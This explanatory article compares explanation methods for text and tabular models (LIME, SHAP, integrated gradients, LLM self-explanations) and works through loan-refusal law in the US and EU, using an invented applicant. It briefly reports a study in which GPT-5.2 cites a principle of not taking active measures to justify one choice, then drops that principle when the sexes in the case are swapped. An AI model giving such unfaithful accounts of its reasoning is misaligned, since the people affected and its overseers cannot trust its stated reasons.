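# Explaining language models in medicine, law and finance, and how text differs from tables

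## Tables, texts and the standard ways to explain a model

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that show people why a computer model produced a particular output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a paragraph of advice. A model here is a program containing numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit past cases with known results. A modern model may hold billions of these numbers, and nobody can find the reason for one output by looking through them, so researchers have devised separate methods to explain outputs.

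Much of that work concerned tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns. Doctors, lawyers and lenders also work with documents, and they increasingly use natural language processing (NLP) on them. NLP is software that classifies, searches, summarises or writes human language. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) say in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* that findings from general machine learning do not transfer directly to text. They give this as a reason for interviewing practitioners, not as a finding from the interviews. The claim may well be right, but it doesn't separate three differences between text and tables. A letter is a different kind of data from a table row, people usually run a different kind of model on it, and it usually gives the model far more inputs. Any of these differences could make an explanation method fail on a letter, and the remedy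 depends on which one is responsible.

### One applicant, as a row and as a letter

Take an invented applicant for a loan. In the lender's table she is one row:

| Income (thousands a year) | Years in current job | Past defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 2 |

In a lender's table, each column is a feature, the usual term for one input to a model. Each column has a name and a fixed meaning. A 2 under "past defaults" means the same thing in every row, and moving the column would not change that. If the lender does not know the number, an empty cell shows that it is missing.

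Her application letter contains these two sentences: "I defaulted twice in 2019, when I was recovering from surgery. I have not missed a payment since." The features here are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as its units. "Missed" sounds bad for a borrower, but here it is part of good news because "not" comes before it. Order matters too, since "the bank owes the applicant" and "the applicant owes the bank" contain the same words but mean different things. "Interest" means one thing next to "rate" and another next to "gardening", and "in the red" means in debt. A table can show a missing value as an empty cell, but if she had left her defaults out of the letter, no gap in the text would mark the omission.

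Tables and texts can both have few or many inputs. Her row has three features, but a large credit file can have hundreds of columns. A text can be a six-word sentence or a full letter, which may have several hundred tokens.

### From word counts to language models

The simplest models for text treat it almost as a table. A bag-of-words model gives every word in the vocabulary its own column and records how often the word occurs, ignoring order. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes how a linear classifier on these counts stays readable. If "excellent" has a large positive weight, the word pushes a review towards "positive". But the weights can mislead. When several words tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, as disease codes do in hospital discharge letters, the model spreads the weight across them, and a less important word that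 occurs alone can end up with a larger weight than any of them. Because a bag-of-words model ignores word order, it also cannot distinguish "the bank owes the client" from "the client owes the bank".

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design that takes order and context into account. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens, and a mechanism called attention sets how much each one contributes. After some layers, the vector for "missed" in the applicant's letter depends on the "not" before it. In BERT, an older transformer still common in classifiers, this information can come from tokens on both sides, whereas in the GPT family it can come only from earlier tokens, which suits a model that writes text one token at a time. A large language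 model (LLM) is a large transformer that generates text in this way and that users can instruct in ordinary language.

The kind of data therefore doesn't determine the kind of model. A word-count classifier takes in text and is easy to inspect. An LLM can take in a table row written out as a sentence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this with patient and income records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ("This is a male patient…").

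### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its computation directly. A short scorecard is the standard example. One remedy for an opaque model is to build an interpretable one instead. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the model has given its output and doesn't change the model. The most common type is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its effect on one output.

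Two properties matter in any kind of explanation, and people confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. They argue that the judge may be worst off when the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

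User tests do not show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its reasons, but picks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn that highlighted punctuation goes with wrong answers. Yet none of the highlights explain how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of an explanation, and that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested the same way. Because explanations simplify, they expect no method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to measure how faithful a method is on a given task.

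### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates a complicated model by a simple one that only has to hold near the case in question. It needs no access to the model's insides, only the ability to run it many times. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the steps for a document:

1. Make altered copies (perturbations), 5,000 by default. For each copy, draw a random number of distinct words and delete them wherever they occur.
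2. Run the model on each copy and record the output, for instance the probability of "good risk".
3. Give each copy a weight. Copies with few deletions resemble the original and count for more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in this linear model is its score.

The version of LIME for tables uses the same idea as the version for text, but most of the procedure differs. It divides column values into ranges, uses those ranges as features, and measures closeness with a different formula. People who compare "LIME on text" with "LIME on tables" are therefore comparing two procedures as well as two kinds of data.

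Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives sensible explanations for simple text models. If the model is linear, a word's score is close to the model's weight for the word times the word's value in the document. But step 3 needs a setting for how fast the weights fall off with distance, and they know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at one setting and in favour of it at another. Earlier work had found the same problem on tables, so this problem, at least, is not specific to text.

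### SHAP, with a worked example

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find the fair share of one employee, compare the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. That average is her Shapley value. In a model, features take the place of employees and the output takes the place of profit:

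φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all n features are put in random order.

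Suppose the lender now uses a linear score that starts at 540 points, adds 2 for every thousand of income and 5 for every year in the job, and subtracts 40 for every past default. Applicants on average earn 40 thousand, have been in the job for 4 years and have 0.5 past defaults, so the average score is 620. The applicant above scores 550.

The formula becomes simpler for a linear score. Assume that an unknown feature is set to its average, whatever the known features are. Adding "past defaults" to any set of known features then replaces the average of 0.5 with her actual 2 and always changes the score by the same amount. So every difference in the sum equals the weight times her value minus the average, or −40 × (2 − 0.5) = −60.

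| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +2 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Years in job | +5 | 6 | 4 | +10 |
| Past defaults | −40 | 2 | 0.5 | −60 |

The three values add up to −70, exactly the gap between her 550 and the average 620. (Lundberg and Lee write the fixed starting amount, here 540, as the base for linear models. By their own definition the base is the average prediction, and only 620 makes the sum work.)

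The −60 is relative to the average applicant. The same two defaults contribute −80 points relative to a person with no defaults, and nothing relative to a person who also has two. Chen and colleagues show that a careless reference point can produce odd results. They take a linear model with a column for sex and use zero as the reference for every feature. Being male then contributes nothing to a man's prediction if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model and the man are the same.

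Every version of SHAP requires a choice about what to substitute for an absent feature. One option is to draw values at random from other people. Another is to draw only values that fit what is known, so that a low income makes certain jobs more likely. The second option spreads credit over correlated columns, including columns the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that had no input for body mass index, yet body mass index came out as important because it correlates with features such as arm circumference and blood pressure. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they want authors to report along with the scores.

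The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Three features make 8 possible sets and thirty make more than a billion, so for anything longer than a short sentence the software has to sample the sets or exploit some special structure of the model.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's internals. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the applicant's own values is not enough. If a score rises with income up to a ceiling and then stays flat, the gradient for income is zero for an applicant well above the ceiling, even though her income raised her score.

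The method therefore starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

In practice, 20 to 300 small steps approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. The lender's model is linear, so its gradient for defaults is −40 everywhere. With the average applicant as the baseline, the score for defaults is again 1.5 × −40 = −60.

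On other models, the two methods can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a model whose output equals the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input alone determines the output. The Shapley formula gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which seems fair. Two correct calculations can therefore give the same applicant different reasons, even when the model's inputs include no text.

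### The same methods on a sentence

Back to the letter, and to "I have not missed a payment since". Let a model give the probability that the writer is a good risk, keep the rest of the sentence in place, and switch only "not" and "missed" on and off. Invented outputs might look like this:

| Words present | Probability of "good risk" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.50 |
| "missed" only | 0.20 |
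| both | 0.70 |

With two features, each one's Shapley value is the plain average of its effect alone and its effect when the other is present. "Not" changes nothing by itself and adds 0.50 when "missed" is there, so it scores +0.25. "Missed" subtracts 0.30 by itself and adds 0.20 after "not", so it scores −0.05. The total, +0.20, is correct, but a reader of the highlighted sentence sees "missed" marked faintly against the applicant, although it helps her in the sentence she wrote. This is the basic limit of single-word scores, which average a word's effects even when they are opposite.

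LIME would give the same two scores here if it weighted the four versions equally, but its linear approximation would predict 0.575 for the full sentence, where the model's output is 0.70. Lundberg and Lee emphasize that SHAP values, unlike LIME's scores, always add up to the model's actual output.

Some of the altered copies are not English ("I have not a payment since"). Altered table rows can also be unrealistic, for example by giving a person half a default. Integrated gradients goes further from real language. Its usual baseline for text is a vector of zeros for each token, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge does not correspond to any valid input. They use it because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for "no information".

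These methods produce lists of words with numbers, which can be very useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied theirs to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The model treated "how many" as evidence for a numerical answer, as it should, but it also treated "Charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which is an accident of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The scores can also predict how the output will change when words are deleted. In an example on the project's introductory page, *LIME*,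 a message has a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should leave 0.31, and the actual output was close to that.

Such a forecast holds for that message but may not hold for others. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example in which LIME assigns "not" a positive score in a film review containing "not bad". A user who applied that score to a review containing "not good" would mispredict the model's output. The lender's score, by contrast, is linear, so each default lowers it by 40 for every applicant. With a more complicated model of the same table, the effect of a default could vary between applicants.

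### Explanations that the model writes itself

Unlike a scorecard, an LLM can write reasons for its answer when a user asks. These reasons, along with any step-by-step reasoning before the answer, are called a self-explanation. Readers need no training to follow one, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, find that people tend to rate self-explanations as highly plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, however, because they argue that the model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate view of how the answer came about. The usual check, deleting words from the input and seeing whether the output changes, also works badly, since an LLM may give the same answer from general knowledge even without the relevant words.

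Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness differently, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 7,000 pairs of similar cases to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A panel of five models, some of them among the 18, predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, closing between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations that a different model had written for the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five models on the panel to predict the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between the deaths of four men and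 four women. It let the men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but took active measures when the sexes were swapped.

This is the most encouraging evidence for self-explanations, but the researchers made the cases by turning tables with a handful of columns into sentences. The evidence is therefore more informative about LLMs than about long, untidy documents.

### Four purposes

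Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to use it for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several ways people use explanations with each other, including to check that the explainer is right, to assign blame and to justify themselves. Most explanations of software used in the professions serve one of four purposes. The table shows who typically has each purpose.

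| Purpose | Hospital | Court | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one decision | Doctor about to act on a prediction | Judge who receives a risk prediction | Loan officer or analyst about to rely on a score |
| Justifying it to the person affected | Doctor, to the patient | Judge, to the defendant or losing party | Lender, to the refused applicant |
| Debugging the model | Hospital data team or supplier | Supplier's engineers | Model developers |
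| Auditing the model | Safety committee or regulator | Oversight body | Internal risk staff and banking supervisor |

An expert checking a prediction needs an explanation she can compare with her own knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it, and who can then accept or reject the prediction. An engineer who is debugging cares most about the wrong outputs, and an absurd reason such as "Posting" helps her because it shows what to fix. In a letter to a refused applicant, the same reason would be true but would not help her.

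The choice between versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. Auditors look for patterns over many cases, and Chen and colleagues point out that spreading credit over correlated columns can help reveal a model that relies on a protected trait, such as sex, through other columns correlated with it. A lender who has to give an applicant reasons needs a version that credits only the columns the model used, because a column it never used is not a reason for the refusal.

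## A refused loan: reasons from a table and reasons from documents

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. Lenders meet it by sending an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones, so a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

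Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection to credit (the bureau's example is the age of a car). But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

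For a lender with a table, then, the legal minimum is a few column names, provided they are the right ones.

### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the columns. Both list the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

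The applicant from the previous section scores 550. Suppose the pass mark is 600, and that people who only just pass earn 29 thousand on average, have been in their jobs for 9 years and have one past default, which gives them 603 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | −20 | 58 | +2 |
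| Years in job | 30 | 20 | +10 | 45 | −15 |
| Past defaults | −80 | −20 | −60 | −40 | −40 |

The lender's notice complies whether it compares her with all applicants or only with those who just passed, but the reasons differ. In the first comparison, they are past defaults and income. Past defaults remain a reason in the second, but her six years in her current job replace income, even though they helped her in the first.

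The gaps in the first comparison are also her SHAP values from the previous section. Lenders with more complicated models can try to rely on this match, because the commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar". But if the effect of a default depends on income, the model has no separate points for defaults, so neither accepted method produces a result to compare with the SHAP values.

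### What counts as a reason in a letter

Suppose the lender also collects bank statements, a business plan and a letter from the applicant. A language model reads everything and estimates the probability that she will repay, and the lender refuses the loan because the probability is too low. The documents have no column names to copy into the notice, but the lender could name a word, a passage or an inference that the model drew.

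A single word is a poor reason to give for a refusal. The word "missed" can count against her even in the sentence "I have not missed a payment since". If the notice gave only that word, she would not know what to correct or dispute.

A passage is better because she can find it and read it. But suppose the notice quotes the sentence where she says she defaulted twice in 2019 while recovering from surgery. The model might have counted the defaults against her, or the surgery, or the fact that she offered an excuse. The quoted sentence doesn't show which, whereas a column called "past defaults" would rule out the last two. Lenders need not explain how a factor counted, which does little harm when the factor's name has only one meaning. When the factor is given as a sentence, the applicant could be left guessing what it was.

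Passages also repeat one another. Her defaults appear in the letter, in the bank statements as returned payments, and in the plan's section on her finances. Suppose any one of these mentions lowers the probability by 0.30 and further mentions add nothing. If the lender deletes one mention to measure its effect, the probability does not change, because the other two remain. SHAP divides the 0.30 equally, so each mention scores 0.10. A remark in the plan about slow winter sales, with a score of 0.12, then ranks above all three. If four or more such remarks outrank the defaults, a list of the top four passages omits the principal reason, which the commentary forbids. Correlated columns cause the same problem in tables, but a lender can group related columns once, in advance. With documents, someone has to recognise in every new file which differently worded passages concern the same fact.

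Most people would call an inference such as "irregular income" or "plan underestimates costs" a reason. It is also the hardest to check, because the documents may contain neither phrase. But the law has long accepted inferences from people. When a loan officer decides by judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors in the record that she "actually reviewed". Nobody can inspect her reasoning directly, so the lender largely has to trust her account of it.

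The results of Mayne and colleagues support giving an LLM's written reasons some weight, but not complete trust. A lender also has less excuse for accepting an LLM's reasons unchecked than an officer's, because it can rerun the LLM on an altered file to see whether the stated reason affects the decision.

Two further rules in the commentary matter for lenders that add documents to an existing scorecard. If an applicant passes the scorecard and an officer then refuses her on judgement, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard considered the same factors. If she falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. The CFPB wrote these rules for human reviewers. Applied by analogy to a language model at the second stage, they would stop a lender from citing the scorecard's column names when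 it refused the application because of the letter.

Under the other rule, a lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason. But a language model may well rate a business plan lower because it lacks a cash-flow forecast. The lender then has to describe that factor accurately without giving missing information as the reason, and the commentary offers no wording for this. The problem is smaller with a table, where only the listed columns can be empty, than with a plan, which can omit indefinitely many things.

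### The withdrawn circular

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists them, including a companion circular on how lenders should use the sample forms for notices.

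The withdrawal of the circular gave lenders no new defence, because the duty it interpreted comes from the Act and Regulation B, which both remain in force. The commentary also remains in force. It requires the reasons given to match the factors actually scored, and it makes no exception for models that make this difficult. Lenders have lost a clear statement of how the bureau reads the law, and they may reasonably expect the bureau to enforce it less.

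The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The amended rule drops the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for particular groups. None of these changes concerns adverse action notices, but the loss of the effects test makes accurate notices more important to applicants. If a language model penalises a style of writing that is common in one ethnic group, applicants refused as a result can no longer rely on the regulation's effects test, and a truthful reason may be one of the few signs they get that something is wrong.

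### A right to an explanation in Europe

European applicants have a right with a different purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued in 2025.

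A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed much more to check the answer, including the formula, her value for every factor and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding twelve months.

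The CJEU held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data and why the two assessments differ. It must do this even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

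The right applies to more lenders than its wording suggests. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a bank might argue that a score only informs its decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

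The explanation has to let the applicant contest the decision, so it must contain more than a US notice does. "Length of residence" would probably not satisfy the CJEU, because it reveals nothing about the procedure. The CJEU did not prescribe a format, but it suggested that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. That suggestion was made to one court about one kind of case, and is not a general rule for lenders.

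### Would different data have changed the result?

On the scorecard, such an account takes a few lines of arithmetic. The applicant needs 50 more points. An income of 55 thousand, 16 years in her job, or a record with no defaults would each have been enough. Having only one default would have brought her score to 590, which is still too low, but earning 5 thousand more as well would have been enough. She cannot undo a default, so some of this is useless as advice, but all of it is true of the model and she can dispute it.

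It is much less clear what to vary in a letter. The lender could delete the sentence about the defaults and report that the model would then have approved her, but that amounts to telling her she should have kept quiet about them. It could instead reword the sentence without changing the facts. If "I fell behind on two loans after an operation" would have got her the money and "I defaulted twice" did not, then the wording decided her case, and an honest lender would have to admit that.

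The CJEU's phrase refers to variation in the *personal data*, which fits facts about the applicant better than words. So the natural test is to change a fact, such as one default instead of two. In a table that means changing one cell, but in a file of documents the letter, the bank statements and the plan must all change consistently, and there are countless ways to write the new versions. Testing a single rewritten letter proves little, because the new wording may have affected the output as much as the new fact.

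A lender could deal with this by making two sets of altered files. The first keeps her facts the same and changes only the wording, while the second also reduces her defaults to one. If the model refuses 46 of the 50 files in the first set and 9 of the 50 in the second, the lender can fairly tell her that the second default made the difference. If it refuses only 25 of the first 50, the result depends too much on phrasing for any statement about her facts to explain it. An LLM can easily write the altered files, but somebody has to check that it made no other changes. The counterfactual account can therefore make sense for prose if it concerns facts and the lender has tested it over many wordings, two precautions that a scorecard doesn't need.

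Such tests can also reveal something the applicant has a right to object to. Suppose the refusals stop when the lender removes the mention of surgery from her letter but keeps both defaults. The model was then relying on her health. Health data is one of the special categories that Article 22 bars from automated decisions except under narrow conditions. A model given a table with no health column could not use her health so directly. The letter supplied this information although nobody at the bank asked for it, and telling her only that the bank "used your letter" would hide the model's use of it.

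### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals for purposes other than detecting fraud. It also lists helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output properly. In lending, the user is the bank, not the applicant. Article 86 lets the applicant ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision rests on the system's output and significantly affects her. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it, so it may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's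 rule on automated decisions does not apply.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III.

Neither article specifies a method, and people who have to comply find this difficult. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI between December 2024 and March 2025. Several complained that the Act does not define what counts as interpretable. One called SHAP too technical for most end users, and others feared that companies would produce superficial explanations just to meet the rules. The researchers approached 50 people, but the eight they interviewed are too few to establish how common these views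 are, and the fear about companies is a prediction. It is still plausible, particularly for text, because a letter with parts highlighted looks like an explanation even when it is a bad one, and Article 13 provides no test that would reveal this.

### Bank supervisors treat generative models separately

Unlike the applicant, a bank's supervisors want to know whether the bank understands and controls its models. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The guidance covers how banks develop,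 test, monitor and govern such models. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), on the ground that they are novel and changing quickly.

The guidance covers a BERT classifier that the bank trains on old letters to predict default, but not an LLM that the bank asks to read the applicant's letter and return the same probability, even though the data, the task and the consequences for the applicant are identical. A generative model adapted to output only a probability doesn't fit clearly into either category. Regulation B makes no such distinction, so the bank owes the applicant the same notice either way.

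Because the guidance is not binding, the practical difference is smaller. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on any tool the guidance excludes, such as an LLM. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

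By June 2026, before the rules had caught up, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners that explicitly includes credit decisions. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of that autumn.

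The November framework fills part of the gap, since the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and refers examiners to the April guidance for the rest. It does not require any particular form of explanation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of several factors a bank may weigh when classifying a use by risk. The firm also notes that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, and that the OCC acknowledges opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain.

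In the framework, the OCC suggests that banks classify risk by potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much agency they give the system, rather than by technical sophistication. By that standard, the classifier and the LLM that read the same letter belong in the same tier, which fits badly with the split between the two documents.

### Letting an LLM write the reasons

Many lenders will want LLMs for a more modest job, turning the output of an ordinary credit model into sentences. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether LLMs can be trusted with this. They trained two models to predict default, using 39,239 loans made between 2007 and 2011 through the online lender LendingClub, each with 24 features. The first, a logistic regression, adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does. The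 second, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and can capture interactions between features. For every loan, they ranked the features by their contribution, using the weights for logistic regression and SHAP for XGBoost.

In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the finished ranking and had to reproduce it. Across 3,000 outputs they made one mistake, when Claude changed delinquencies in the "past 2 years" to the "past 2 months". In a real notice, that mistake would give the applicant a false reason. Geng and colleagues conclude that LLMs are suited to putting existing attributions into words. The result is reassuring but narrow, because the LLMs had to copy a list and weren't allowed to write any prose. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether they would make mistakes in full sentences, such as claiming that a high income hurt the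 applicant when it helped.

In the second experiment, the LLMs received the borrower's 24 values and the model's predicted probability, but not the ranking. They had to name the four features that contributed most, roughly the number in an adverse action notice. In some runs they also received two solved examples. The table gives the average share of the four that matched the reference. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

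| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without examples, half of the results are worse than chance. Even in the best condition, GPT-4-turbo got all four features right for only 13 of 500 borrowers. A lender that sent out these lists would routinely give people the wrong reasons for the model's decision.

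Some of the disagreement probably comes from the reference explanations used to judge the LLM. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiply each weight by the borrower's value without first subtracting an average. An ordinary credit score of 700 can then rank as a leading contribution, because the formula in effect compares it with zero. Both of the CFPB's methods compare the applicant with other applicants, so an ordinary score would hardly matter. An LLM that left it out might be closer to a lawful notice than the reference was. The features also include near-duplicates, such as the highest and lowest credit scores on file, which are only four points apart in the examples shown. If the LLM picks one and the reference has the other, they don't count as a match, though the applicant would learn the same thing. The solved examples were also the two most extreme borrowers in the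 training data, one with a recorded income of 6 million dollars, so they offered little guidance on typical cases.

Better measures would raise the scores, but the main obstacle would remain: the LLM saw only one borrower and one probability, and nothing about how the credit model treats anyone else. Many different models would give that borrower the same probability for different reasons. An LLM given such a prompt can at most name the factors that usually matter in lending. Newer LLMs may guess better, but they would still be guessing unless they could query the credit model or see its attributions.

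So an LLM is fairly safe when a separate method has already ranked a list of named factors, but unsafe when it has to produce the ranking itself. A scorecard provides such a list, whereas an attribution method run on the applicant's letter gives scores for several hundred tokens. If the lender asks an LLM to condense these into a reason such as "unstable income", the LLM chooses the reason as well as wording it. The experiment with the copied rankings did not test that task.

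## What practitioners report, and how often explanation methods disagree

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people who explain language software for a living about how well the methods work in practice. They contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found one more through a referral. The interviews took place by video call between December 2023 and September 2024. Most participants were data scientists or engineers at technology companies. One worked in financial services and none worked for a hospital, a court or a law firm, though some had taken part in medical, legal or insurance projects. Their answers therefore reflect the difficulties of people who build such software more than those of doctors, judges or loan officers.

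Explanations were a main requirement for seven of the 15 interviewees, including people who worked in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. Five treated them as an extra feature, and three as neither. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs to clients and users. They valued faithfulness and simplicity above all, which can conflict because a short account of a complicated model has to leave something out. Eleven found the methods they used insufficient.

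Eight interviewees named SHAP, seven named LIME, and six named gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. The paper also reports that 15 of 15, or 100 per cent, used perturbation methods, the family that includes SHAP and LIME. This figure may count mentions rather than people, since eight and seven make 15. It can be right only if nobody used both methods, yet the paper describes the experts as using "either or both". The number of practitioners is also inconsistent. The list of interviewees has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the limitations section gives nine and six. The 100 per cent figure is not safe to quote, although these errors matter little to the overall picture.

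### Where the claim about text comes from

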